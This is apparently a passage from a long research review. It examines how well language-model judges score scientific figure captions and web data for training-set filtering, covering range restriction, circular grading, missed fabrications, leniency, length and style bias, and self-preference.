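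The newer judges also receive the figure's image, while GPT-4 had only the caption and the paragraphs. The image should help a judge detect false statements, but it doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to people's. On the text-rich benchmark in *Prometheus-Vision*, GPT-4's scores correlated slightly better with human ratings than those of GPT-4V, the version that accepts images. A judge that receives the image may also give higher scores to captions that describe the chart's appearance, a feature that correlated only weakly with the doctoral students' rankings.

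The change in answer format is smaller. Hsu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its rating, while both 2025 prompts contain instructions to give only a number. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. In the 2023 prompt, the rating came before the explanation. If GPT-4 answered in that order, dropping the explanation should have little effect on the score.

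The subject matter has changed much more. SciCap-Eval covers three areas of computer science, and most of its figures are line charts. The enlarged SciCap adds physics, mathematics, economics, statistics, quantitative biology, quantitative finance and electrical engineering. Its figures also include scatterplots, bar charts, node diagrams and equations, according to Huang and colleagues' retrospective. The students who ranked captions for SciCap-Eval did not judge any from these added fields.

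Caption length also varies by field. In *Summaries as Captions*, Huang and colleagues found that captions of around ten tokens were more common in computer science, mathematics, statistics and electrical engineering than in condensed-matter physics, quantum physics or quantitative biology. A caption that seems normal to a computer scientist might seem sparse to a physicist. If all fields shared one threshold, filtering with a judge that gives longer captions higher scores would remove a larger share of computer science captions than of physics captions, even if specialists in both fields were equally satisfied with their captions.

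Finally, the filters process only author-written captions. In SciCap-Eval, five of every six captions were machine-written, and some were garbled. The doctoral students' rankings were therefore mostly a test of whether GPT-4 could compare machine-written captions with one another or with an author's caption. A filter has to separate good author-written captions from bad ones, which may differ much less in quality than the captions in SciCap-Eval.

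### When captions differ less in quality

Range restriction lowers a judge's correlation with people because the judge's errors stay the same size while the real differences between captions shrink.

R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives a standard formula for this effect, known as Thorndike's Case 2, which estimates the correlation over the full range from the correlation over a restricted one. Rearranged to go the other way, it is:

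r = R × u / √(1 − R² + R² × u²)

R is the correlation over the full range and r the correlation over the narrower one. The ratio u is the standard deviation of quality in the narrower range divided by that in the full range; *Direct Selection* explains it in more detail. If R is 0.5 and the spread of quality halves, u is 0.5 and r is 0.25/√0.8125, or 0.28. If the spread shrinks by a fifth, r is 0.42. The formula assumes that the relation is linear and that the errors are about equally large everywhere on the scale.

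Nobody has measured u for author-written captions. GPT-4o's 3,000 scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and it would have been 1.7 if GPT-4o had used all six scores equally often. The scores therefore weren't tightly bunched, and assuming that the spread halves may be too pessimistic. But Hsu and colleagues don't report the spread of GPT-4's scores on SciCap-Eval, so the two spreads can't be compared. Part of any judge's spread also comes from its own errors.

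The range could also be wider, because a filter compares captions from different papers, and quality might differ greatly between papers. The doctoral students' rankings leave out those differences. When u is above 1, the formula gives a higher correlation. The correlation could therefore be higher or lower than 0.5, and nothing in the 2023 data supports assuming that it stayed the same.

The formula fits more closely for the captions that pass the filter, because the filter selects captions by the score itself. Among the captions that GPT-4o gave a 5 or a 6, the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.48, a third of that for all 3,000. If the correlation with human ratings were 0.5 for the whole set, it would be about 0.19 for the captions that passed. A score of 6 would then be only weak evidence that a caption is better than one with a 5. Kim and colleagues relied on that distinction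 when they required all the examples in GPT-4o's prompt to have a score of 6. The requirement may have done no harm if the 5s were good too, but it can't have helped much in picking out the best captions.

### A check from outside

Unlike the two caption filters, a filter for ordinary web images was tested against a measure that came from neither the judge nor its copy. In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, score 5,000 image-caption pairs from 1 to 10 and explain each score. Half the pairs came from a noisy web collection and half from a collection with carefully rewritten captions. The researchers reviewed all the annotations by hand but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini or how many scores they changed, so the review provides no measure of agreement with people.

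They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a compact model, on the scores and explanations. They used it to score 20,000 new pairs and kept about 3,500 that scored 9 or higher. For comparison, they drew a random sample of the same size.

The outside measure was CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the image and text belong together. The average similarity between image and caption was 0.313 in the filtered set, 0.297 in the random selection and 0.298 in the full set. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, since the t-statistic was 15.87. But with thousands of pairs in each group, even a modest difference produces a large t-statistic, and this difference is about 0.38 standard deviations. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a pair from the filtered set would have a higher similarity than a pair from the random selection about 61% of the time,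 compared with 50% if the filter did nothing.

Toibazar and colleagues also scored 4,994 pairs from the web collection without removing any, and the average similarity rose steadily with the score:

| Score from the compact model | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 577 | 246 | 3,238 | 933 |
| Average CLIP similarity | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The scorer had clearly learned something about whether a caption fits its image. Lowering the threshold from 9 to 7 would keep 4,171 of these pairs instead of 933, although the average similarity of the added pairs is only 0.02 lower.

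CLIP similarity is a reasonable test for web images, where many captions have little to do with the picture. It would be a poor substitute for the judgments of readers of scientific papers, whose usual complaint is that a caption is too vague. The caption "Accuracy against training size." matches the tagger chart, so a high similarity score would not be evidence that the caption helps anyone understand the result.

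## Does filtering on these scores produce a better model?

Researchers filter captions to get a better caption generator, but CLIP similarity and judge scores rate the captions that the filter keeps, not the generator trained on them. Neither of the two caption-filtering papers had human readers compare generators trained with and without the filter. Researchers have run better-controlled tests on web text and web images, and most found that filtering helped.

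### Why agreement with people isn't enough

A filter can be useful even if its scores match readers' opinions only loosely. Suppose that the scores and readers' opinions both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, and that the filter drops the quarter of captions with the lowest scores. It would remove about 59% of the captions in the readers' worst tenth and only 4% of those in their best tenth. The average quality of the remaining captions would rise by only about 0.2 standard deviations. But the generator could still improve a lot if the worst captions cause most of the harm in training.

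A filter can also improve a model for a reason largely unrelated to what its score is meant to measure. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines a common filter for the web text used to train language models. A classifier learns to distinguish a small set of good documents from a large ordinary pool, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring documents in the pool. The paper compares this with importance sampling, which draws documents so that the sample as a whole resembles the good set. Importance sampling produced models that better predicted the good set's text. But the classifier also implicitly filters the good set, scoring some of its documents higher than others, and this improved performance on other tasks.

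In *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compares ways of filtering web text, a filter that agreed well with people produced a weaker model than some other filters did. The filter, AskLLM, prompts a language model to judge whether a document is worth training on. Its ROC-AUC against human judgments was about 82%, meaning that it would score a document people considered good above one they didn't about 82% of the time. But a model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5% on benchmark tasks, while other selections led to scores above 31%. People may value qualities that don't help a model learn. A selection can also consist of good documents that are too similar, which people wouldn't notice when rating them one at a time.

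### An experiment that would isolate the filter

To measure what the scores contribute, researchers could fine-tune the same model, with the same settings and number of training steps, on three sets of author-written captions:

- the captions that pass the filter
- a random selection of the same size from the unfiltered captions
- a selection of the same size whose captions are as long as the filtered ones, chosen without using the scores

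The random selection controls for the number of captions, and the length-matched selection controls for the judge's possible preference for longer captions. If training on the length-matched captions produced an equally good generator, the researchers could have selected captions by word count instead of using the judge.

Readers who know the subject would then compare the generators' captions for new figures, without being told which generator wrote each one. The researchers should also train each generator more than once, because random factors such as the order of the training examples affect the result.

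A lenient filter might make little difference. GPT-4o gave three-quarters of its sample a 5 or a 6, so about three-quarters of a random selection would pass a threshold of 5, and a generator trained on filtered captions would train on much the same material as one trained on a random selection. If readers preferred the filtered generator's caption 55% of the time, researchers would need about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level. For a preference of 60%, they would need about 200. The expert comparison in the MLBCAP study covered 91 figures.

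### What the caption studies tested

In the MLBCAP paper, Kim and colleagues report how the filter affected two of their generators. They used 200 random figures from the SciCap test set and the 1-to-6 scoring method from SciCap-Eval:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.612 | 4.575 |
| With the quality filter | 4.905 | 4.910 |
| With the filter and a description of the image | 5.030 | 5.005 |

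The filter raised the scores by 0.29 and 0.34 points, more than twice as much as the image descriptions did. Both gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because each would have a standard error of only about 0.14 even if these scores varied as much as GPT-4o's scores for the 3,000 training captions.

It is much less clear what caused the gains, because the paper doesn't state what the base models were trained on. If they were trained on the raw collection, the filtered models also benefited from the rules that removed one-sentence captions and those without a final full stop. A generator trained only on captions of two or more sentences will tend to write longer ones, and the judge may have rewarded the length. If "base model" means a model with no caption training, the gains include everything the filtered models learned from fine-tuning. The gains would reflect the scores alone only if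 the base models had trained on captions that passed all the other rules, ideally the same number as the filtered models used.

Kim and colleagues used the same kind of judge score to choose the training captions and to grade the generated ones, so the gains are only weak evidence that readers would find the generated captions better.

The human evaluations don't show whether filtering produces a better model, because they didn't include a model trained on unfiltered captions. The LLaMA, Yi and Pegasus models that the vision experts compared with MLBCAP had all been trained on captions scored 5 or 6. MLBCAP's own captions came mostly from GPT-4o, which had no caption training. When GPT-4o selected the final caption, it picked its own 89.38% of the time, LLaMA's 6.17%, Yi's 4.23% and Pegasus's 0.19%. So when the experts preferred MLBCAP, they mainly preferred GPT-4o's writing to that of models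 trained on the filtered data.

The 2024 competition, in which MLBCAP did well, was also limited to figures with a SciCap-Eval score of at least 4, presumably for the author's caption. This excluded the figures with the worst captions, where a better generator might have helped readers most.

In their later paper on personalised captions, Kim and colleagues say the MLBCAP study showed that filtering improves fine-tuned models, but their own results are less encouraging. They trained their Qwen generator only on captions that scored 3 or higher, yet its captions averaged only about 3, slightly lower than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model. Both models' captions scored lower than those written by the papers' authors. The scores came from the same distilled scorer that had selected Qwen's training captions, which should have given Qwen an advantage.

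Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to reproduce the wording of its training captions, whether or not the result is informative. Qwen did match the wording of the original captions better than Gemini, with a ROUGE-L of .555 against .540. But they didn't train a version of Qwen on unfiltered captions, and it might have scored even lower.

They also tried to control quality when generating captions. The version of their generator that predicts a score before writing can receive a fixed score instead. The table shows what happened when the researchers set that score to 6, with the test figures grouped by GPT-4.1's score for the author's caption:

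| Author's caption | Quality, predicted score | Quality, score set to 6 | ROUGE-L, predicted score | ROUGE-L, score set to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.410 | 3.743 | .498 | .469 |
| 2 | 3.236 | 3.423 | .571 | .535 |
| 3 | 3.522 | 3.582 | .574 | .571 |
| 4 | 3.962 | 4.000 | .548 | .553 |
| 5 | 4.406 | 4.435 | .522 | .530 |
| 6 | 4.917 | 4.956 | .502 | .509 |

Quality scores rose in every group, but by less than 0.1 points for figures whose author-written captions had scored 3 or more. No group's average came close to 6. The same distilled scorer apparently produced the scores used to train the generator and the scores used to grade its captions, so the rise mainly shows that the generator had learned how that scorer assigns scores.

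The ROUGE-L results offer a little independent support. When the score was set to 6, the generated captions became less similar to author captions rated 1 to 3 and slightly more similar to those rated 4 to 6, as expected if the generator had become better at imitating good captions in particular. But the increases are only .005 to .008, and the paper gives no margin of error.

Kim and colleagues did this work for the 2025 SciCap competition. Huang and colleagues report that the competition's human judges preferred GPT-4o's plain captions to personalised ones. The scorer similarly rated Gemini above the fine-tuned Qwen. But the competing systems differed in too many ways for the competition result to show whether filtering helped or hurt any of them.

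### How much a circular score can exaggerate

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured the effect of circular grading in machine translation. They trained the same small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. In one run they chose the examples at random, and in three others they took the examples that an automatic quality measure scored highest. They then graded all four models with each of the three measures and with BLEU, which had no part in the selection. These are the results for English to Chinese:

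| Examples chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.16 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 23.07 |

Every filter beat the random selection on all four measures, so the benefit of filtering was probably real. But on each of the three quality measures, the model trained on that measure's own selection scored highest. The xCOMET filter improved the model by 5.28 points on xCOMET, the most of the three filters, but by only 0.75 points on CometKiwi, the least of the three. The caption results may be similar, with a real gain whose size can't be determined from the judge's own scores.

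Grading with a different measure isn't always a solution. Pombal and colleagues warn that related measures often share biases because they have similar training data. By the same reasoning, using GPT-4.1 to grade captions from a generator trained with GPT-4o's scores would be only a partly independent test.

The distortion was greater when researchers used a measure to choose among finished translations instead of training examples. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language-model judge, to choose among 20 candidate translations from Chinese to English. Prometheus 2's average score for the output rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the output's scores on two other measures fell, from 81.58 to 80.78 on COMET and from 49.80 to 46.99 on chrF.

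MLBCAP includes a similar step, in which GPT-4o picks one of four captions. Choosing and editing raised the average score from 5.390 to 5.440 compared with using GPT-4o's caption every time, or ten points over 200 captions. If GPT-4o also did the grading, which the paper doesn't specify, even that small gain could come from using the same model to choose and to grade.

### Tests of models trained on web data

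The method became popular largely through FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of web pages that a Llama-3 judge helped select for educational value. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed a tenth as much text to match models trained on 350 billion tokens of unfiltered English.

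Filtering has also improved models trained on web images and their captions. In *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Sonnet write captions at four set levels of quality, and trained a scorer called UniFilter to tell the levels apart. They then trained CLIP models on data from a pool of 99.6 million image-caption pairs. The average result over 38 test datasets was 25.7 without a filter and 34.3 with the 30% of pairs that UniFilter scored highest. The filtered model did better even though it saw each pair about four times, because all the models trained for 128 million examples. An older filter based on the similarity between image and caption reached 31.5, about two-thirds of UniFilter's gain.

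Another of their experiments, which resembles the caption filters more closely, included a distilled scorer trained on GPT-4V's scores for four qualities of a caption. Wang and colleagues selected captions by each quality in turn, then used 5 billion tokens of each selection to train a model that answers questions about images. The average result was 30.4 when the filter used the quality of the caption's text but only 27.4 when it used "semantic understanding". A filter that involved no language-model judge reached 28.7, and UniFilter reached 31.3. Whether the distilled scorer did better or worse than the filter without a judge therefore depended on which quality it scored. This experiment had no unfiltered model for comparison, but a related one, on documents that mix text and images, did. There, UniFilter raised the average from 21.1 to 28.4 with no worked examples in the prompt, and from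 47.4 to 50.2 with eight.

In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) tested several score thresholds for filtering German web text. A Mistral model scored 1.4 million documents from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a distilled scorer extended the scores to the whole collection. The researchers then trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens at each threshold. A threshold of 1 gave no improvement over using all the documents, even though 53% of the collection scored between 0 and 1. A threshold of 2 helped, and a threshold of 3 gave no further improvement. Documents that scored just below 2 didn't have to be discarded, because rewriting them with another model made them as useful as those above 2.

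A score threshold that suits one judge model may not suit another. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) found that scorers trained on Gemma's labels gave consistently higher scores than those trained on Mistral's or Llama's, although all three ranked documents in nearly the same order. It recommends keeping a fixed percentage of documents instead of everything above a fixed score. The thresholds in the two caption studies, a 3 from GPT-4.1 and a 5 from GPT-4o, may likewise be stricter or more lenient than they look.

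Ali and colleagues also covered every step from human ratings to a trained model, which neither caption study did. Fifteen people rated 511 documents, and the researchers used these ratings to choose three language-model judges and to test the distilled scorers. They then trained 2-billion-parameter models in 13 languages, using only documents above the 70th percentile on all three scorers. On average, these models scored 6.7% higher on benchmarks than models trained on text from an existing rule-based filter, with 15.8% less text. A 60th-percentile cut-off gave a 4.3% gain with 4.8% more text. These results show that the scores worked better than those rules, but not how much filtering helped overall, because the comparison was with another filter and not a random selection.

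These text filters have an advantage over a caption filter because they select educational documents and the benchmarks include school science questions. Even with this advantage, results can depend on how the test is scored. *DataComp-LM* compared a model trained on FineWeb-Edu with one trained on the project's own selection, using the same multiple-choice questions. The two models were about equal when scored with one software package, but the project's model was nearly ten points ahead with another.

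Turki and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with random selection and one of the few estimates of how much results vary by chance. Their scorers learned from curated examples of good text instead of a judge's scores. The researchers trained models with a billion parameters on 103 billion tokens each. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of the text raised average accuracy from 40.2% to 41.9% in Chinese, from 36.4% to 37.5% in Spanish and from 39.5% to 40.9% in French. But changing the random sample used to train a scorer could shift the French result by 0.8 points, so a gain of 1.4 points from a single run is not conclusive.

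One of their experiments suggests that filtering can still work when scorers disagree a fair amount. They filtered French text with a scorer trained on other Romance languages, whose scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with those of the scorer trained on French. The resulting model's accuracy was 40.6%, almost the same as with the French scorer. With a scorer trained on Nordic languages, the correlation was 0.88 and the accuracy was 41.5%. All these differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

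How strictly the text was filtered mattered more. With a scorer trained on many languages, keeping 15% of the French text instead of 10% raised accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1%. There was less Arabic text, so keeping only the best 10% meant repeating it ten times. Accuracy was then 37.0%, compared with 37.6% when the filter kept 56%. Kim and colleagues trained the MLBCAP generators on their 135,935 filtered captions five times over. They didn't test whether a lower threshold, with more captions and fewer repetitions, would have worked better.

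## Where do the scores mislead a filter?

Random errors in a filter let some bad captions into the training set and keep some good ones out, without favouring any kind of caption. Systematic errors affect the same kind of caption every time, so they change what sort of captions remain.

Suppose readers would keep 700 of 1,000 captions and reject the other 300, including 60 that contain a false number. A judge that is wrong about a random tenth of captions keeps 630 good ones and 30 bad ones, about six of which contain a false number. A second judge's only mistake is to miss every false number, so it keeps all 700 good captions and all 60 with false numbers. The second judge agrees with readers on 94% of decisions, compared with 90% for the first. But under the second judge, the share of captions with false numbers rises from 6% to 7.9%, because the filter removes only other captions, while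 under the first it falls to 0.9%.

Distillation makes the difference larger, because a distilled scorer can average out a judge's random errors but learns systematic errors like any other pattern in the scores. A correlation with human ratings doesn't separate the two kinds of error. Random error and many systematic errors lower it, but constant leniency, as in the ten-caption example, doesn't.

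### Invented details

The best evidence of a blind spot in judging scientific figures comes from *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces SciFigBench, which tests how well models describe and reason about 250 charts from arXiv papers, and uses GPT-4o to grade the descriptions. To check the grades, three annotators with graduate-level training in language processing scored 120 descriptions, written by four models for 30 of the charts, and marked the types of error.

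GPT-4o had more help than a caption judge usually gets. It received the chart, an expert's description for comparison, and a checklist of 11 to 15 things to cover, and its task included looking for invented content. Fixed rules then turned its findings into a score out of 100. The table counts the descriptions in which people and GPT-4o marked each error:

| Error | People | GPT-4o | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
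| Invented content | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong number | 55 | 80 | 47 |
| Wrong visual attribute | 68 | 78 | 51 |
| Missing visual features | 11 | 110 | 11 |
| Missing purpose of the chart | 1 | 79 | 1 |
| Missing description of the axes | 1 | 33 | 1 |

GPT-4o reported invented content in only two of the 30 descriptions where people found it, but it caught 47 of 55 wrong numbers. An invented detail may not directly contradict the chart or the expert's description, as a wrong number does. Oamen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o accepts plausible fabrications as valid.

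GPT-4o may have penalised some of the inventions as a different type of error. It found some kind of accuracy error in 118 of the 120 descriptions, and the scoring rules merged penalties for the same words, keeping only the most severe. The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Only 39 of the descriptions had two human scorers, whose high agreement (an alpha of 0.91) was on the overall scores, not the types of error. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a newer judge might do better, but the MLBCAP filter was trained on GPT-4o's scores.

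GPT-4o's scores for the same 120 descriptions had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with the human scores, higher than GPT-4's 0.501 on captions. A model's scores can therefore correlate fairly well with human scores even when the model flags almost none of the invented content that people find.

Exaggerating omissions makes the problem worse. If a judge penalises nearly every omission and rarely detects invented details, adding a plausible one is more likely to raise a caption's score than to lower it. A caption for the hypothetical tagger chart might mention shaded bands showing the variation between runs, although the chart has none. Such a judge might prefer this caption to an accurate one that says less.

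Nobody appears to have measured how often a caption judge passes false captions. In the GPT-4 study, Hsu and colleagues only warned that it could happen. The risk is probably smaller for author-written captions, because authors know their own charts and have little reason to invent details. They can still leave an old number in a caption after updating the chart, and annotators noted a mismatch between caption and figure for at least 96 of the 1,200 published figures in SciFigQual-Bench. The risk is greater when a judge grades machine-generated captions.

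A distilled scorer may be easier to mislead than the judge it imitates. In another SciFigBench test, GPT-4o rewrote 100 captions to include two or three false claims each, and models then described the charts with these captions provided. When a description addressed one of the false claims, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the chart instead of the caption 89% of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B 43% and Phi-4 Multimodal 5%. The distilled scorer in the personalised-caption study was Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, an older and smaller relative of the 8B model. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the 8B one, so size doesn't fully explain the results, and describing a chart is a different task from scoring a caption. But a model that repeats a caption's false claims when describing a chart seems unlikely to lower the caption's score for them.

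### Scores that are too high or too low

The SciFigBench judge's scores averaged 15 points below the human ones on a 100-point scale. The gap ranged from 9.4 points for descriptions by Gemma 3 27B to 25.6 for those by GPT-5.2. With Mistral Large 3 as the judge, the average gap was 9.8 points.

These gaps may not apply to the rest of the benchmark. GPT-4o gave GPT-5.2's descriptions an average of 91.6 across all 250 charts. On the 30 charts in the check, the average it gave can't have been above 74.4, because the human average was 25.6 points higher and the scale stops at 100. Either those charts were unusually hard, or GPT-4o graded them under different conditions.

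If a judge is equally harsh on everything, a lower threshold can compensate. A gap that varies from 9.4 to 25.6 points is harder to correct, because it also changes whose writing passes the filter.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of judges, covering 4,501 ratings and 33 judge set-ups that differed in model, prompt or fine-tuning. The ratings came from an existing survey in which American workers scored AI-written responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 meant the response was just good enough to use without edits.

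All 33 set-ups ranked the responses better than chance. But the share of responses they scored 7 or higher ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Of the set-ups, 29 gave lower average scores than the workers and four gave higher ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average, 3.23 points below the workers', while two fine-tuned set-ups averaged about 1.2 points above it. Only one worker rated each response, so the individual ratings are noisy. As Lyu and Thompson point out, random noise would lower the correlations but shouldn't shift the average, so it doesn't explain these gaps.

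Language-model judges are therefore not always lenient. GPT-4o is plausibly lenient on captions, but nobody has measured this on captions that people also scored.

On web text, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) did find that a model scored leniently. The study tested the 0-to-5 educational-value scale behind FineWeb-Edu. Three master's students rated each of 100 documents by the criteria in the judge's prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's.

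The choice of documents may have enlarged that gap. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz started with documents whose scores changed most when a model rewrote them in a different style, then sampled equally from all of the judge's score levels. The average web page scores only about 1.2, so equal sampling gave high scores much more weight than they have on the web. The judge is also more likely to have overrated documents with high scores.

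### The same content in encyclopedia style

A high enough threshold can correct for a judge's leniency, but no threshold can correct for its preference for a particular style. To test for such a preference, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. Three distilled scorers then rated both versions. Rewriting raised the average score from 1.19 to 1.49 with the FineWeb-Edu scorer, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with the other two.

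According to the paper's abstract, rewriting would reverse the FineWeb-Edu scorer's decision on about 7% of documents. The results section gives 6% for that scorer at a threshold of 3, and over 7% for one of the others. At a threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages wrongly passed the FineWeb-Edu scorer. These are small shares of all pages, but most pages fail the filter because the average score is near 1.2, so the extra pages that pass could be a noticeable part of the filtered set.

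Style may not account for the whole effect. The rewriting model introduced some inaccuracies, as the paper acknowledges, and may have changed the content in other ways. The scorers can also process only 512 tokens at a time, so a more compact version could fit more of a long page's content within that limit. Some pages may have become more educational, since clear organisation helps people learn. The paper doesn't report whether people also preferred the rewritten versions, and it doesn't test a model trained on them.

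Before rewriting, scores in the experiment also differed widely between subjects, with science among the highest. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subjects, each represented by a sample of 20,000 pages. Because of the differences in the original scores, a fixed threshold gives some subjects a larger share of the training set than they had on the web. The designers of an educational filter may want this, but it is a drawback for anyone whose application depends on a low-scoring subject.

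Lyu and Thompson provide indirect evidence that surface features can explain much of a judge's agreement with people. They trained a simple statistical model on 36,649 worker ratings, using only the words in each response and how often they occurred. It correctly predicted which of two responses workers preferred 64.3% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the best judge. A judge could therefore do about as well as these did without understanding the responses, though this doesn't prove that the judges rely on vocabulary. The simple model also had an advantage over most of the judges because it was trained on the workers' own ratings.

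There seems to be no similar rewriting test for scientific captions, but an example shows the risk. "Comparison of tagging accuracy as a function of the number of sentences in the training set." sounds more scholarly than "Accuracy against training size." but tells a reader of the paper almost nothing more. If a judge scored the longer caption higher and the filter kept only that one, the caption generator would learn the formal phrasing but still not learn to state a finding.

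### When scores bunch together

Scores that cluster on a few values make a filter very sensitive to small changes in its threshold. With GPT-4o's scores for the MLBCAP captions, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would remove nearly half of all captions, while lowering it from 5 to 4 would let in only another 5.5%.

A longer scale doesn't necessarily spread the scores out. MLM-Filter, a distilled scorer for web images and their captions, rates four qualities from 1 to 100. Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Filtering*, ran it on two million image-caption pairs and found that it used only a few values often: about five for how well the text matched the image, eight for text quality, nine for semantic understanding and 11 for detail about objects. They were comparing MLM-Filter with their own scorer, and they decided which values counted as common. But if a score has only five common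 values, moving a filter's threshold between two of them changes almost nothing, while moving it past one adds or removes a large block of data.

Their own scorer gave about 300,000 of the two million pairs an 8 or higher out of 10. They trained one model on the top 256,000 pairs and another on the top 558,000, which had to include many pairs that scored below 8. The first model averaged 65.21 over eight tests and the second averaged 61.89, so they concluded that lowering the threshold made the model worse.

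Nearly all of that fall came from one test, which scored the models' captions by their word overlap with reference captions. Scores on it fell from 69.07 to 42.04. Without that test, the averages are 64.66 and 64.73, so the extra data made no overall difference on the remaining tests. The lower-scoring pairs may mainly have changed how the model phrased its captions. That would still matter for a caption generator, but word overlap doesn't measure whether readers would find the captions less helpful.

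Some newer judges also bunch their scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that Qwen3 judges' scores for mathematical solutions were heavily concentrated near 10 out of 10, while GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded essays from the Thai bar exam. The 15 of its grades that the study compared with other graders' were all either 3.5 or 7.5, although the scale included every half point. The model's written explanations were coherent legal analyses, so the problem was turning an assessment into a number.

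When scores bunch near the threshold, a judge can also look accurate on average but make inaccurate decisions. In one of Lyu and Thompson's set-ups, GPT-OSS-120B's scores averaged only 0.12 points higher than the workers' on the nine-point scale. But because so many scores lay close to 7, the share of responses it accepted was 17.3 percentage points too high.

The numbers on the scale can also affect the scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) varied only the numbers that judges could choose from and converted the results to a common scale. Shifting the range lowered the average by 7.5 points on a test of open-ended chat answers. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, changing the prompt also changed the level of the scores but left the solutions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.9. A threshold that works with one prompt and scale may therefore keep far more or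 far fewer texts with another, even if their ranking barely changes.

### A preference for length

Researchers worried about length bias before language models became judges. Hsu and colleagues, citing a 2019 study of summaries by Sun and colleagues, note that automatic measures can favour longer texts. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) credits Ye and colleagues with showing in 2025 that wordiness influences the preferences of language-model judges.

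The human raters in *Summaries as Captions* tended to find longer captions more helpful, so a judge whose scores matched theirs perfectly would also tend to score longer captions higher. A preference for longer captions is a bias only if it is stronger in the judge than in readers.

None of the caption studies reports this comparison. The closest evidence comes from SciFigBench, where GPT-4o marked an omission in 114 of the 120 descriptions and people marked one in only 50. A judge that finds so many gaps will tend to favour texts that mention more. Some of this tendency probably came from the checklist. The caption judges didn't have one, so the tendency may be weaker in caption scores.

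A bias towards longer captions would also add to the effect of other filtering rules. The MLBCAP filter had already removed every one-sentence caption. If the judge then gave higher scores to the longer captions among the rest, the generator would have even fewer examples of brief chart explanations.

### A preference for a model's own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Zheng and colleagues called it self-enhancement bias in 2023, and Panickssery and colleagues linked it in 2024 to a model's ability to recognise text it wrote.

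Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) ran a stricter test in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using tasks that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it passed its own outputs that had failed the check by the rate at which it passed failed outputs from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means that the judge is more lenient toward its own work.

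On code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some judges showed no clear preference, and only two of the 12 showed a statistically significant preference on the instruction-following test. On medical conversations, where the standard was a majority vote of five models, the ratio was 1.5 for GPT-5 but 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which scored its own outputs more harshly than those of other models.

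GPT-5's ratio of 20 compares two small error rates, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly. Part of the ratio could also arise without self-preference, since a model that writes faulty code because it misunderstands the problem may miss the fault for the same reason when it judges the code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should compare a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for wrong answers by an equally capable model. Pombal, Rei and Martins report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty, but the ratio does not include that control.

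*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) isolated self-preference in another way, by comparing how different judges ranked the same medical answers. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen ranked its own answers higher than a panel of other models did. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced self-preference by only about 8%. The judges seem to favour writing that resembles their own, whether or not the author is identified.

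Self-preference can't have affected which captions passed a filter on the original SciCap, because its papers are older than GPT-4o. It could affect newer collections, where some authors may have let a model write or polish their captions. A judge from the same model family might pass more of those captions, and a generator trained on them would pick up the model's style.

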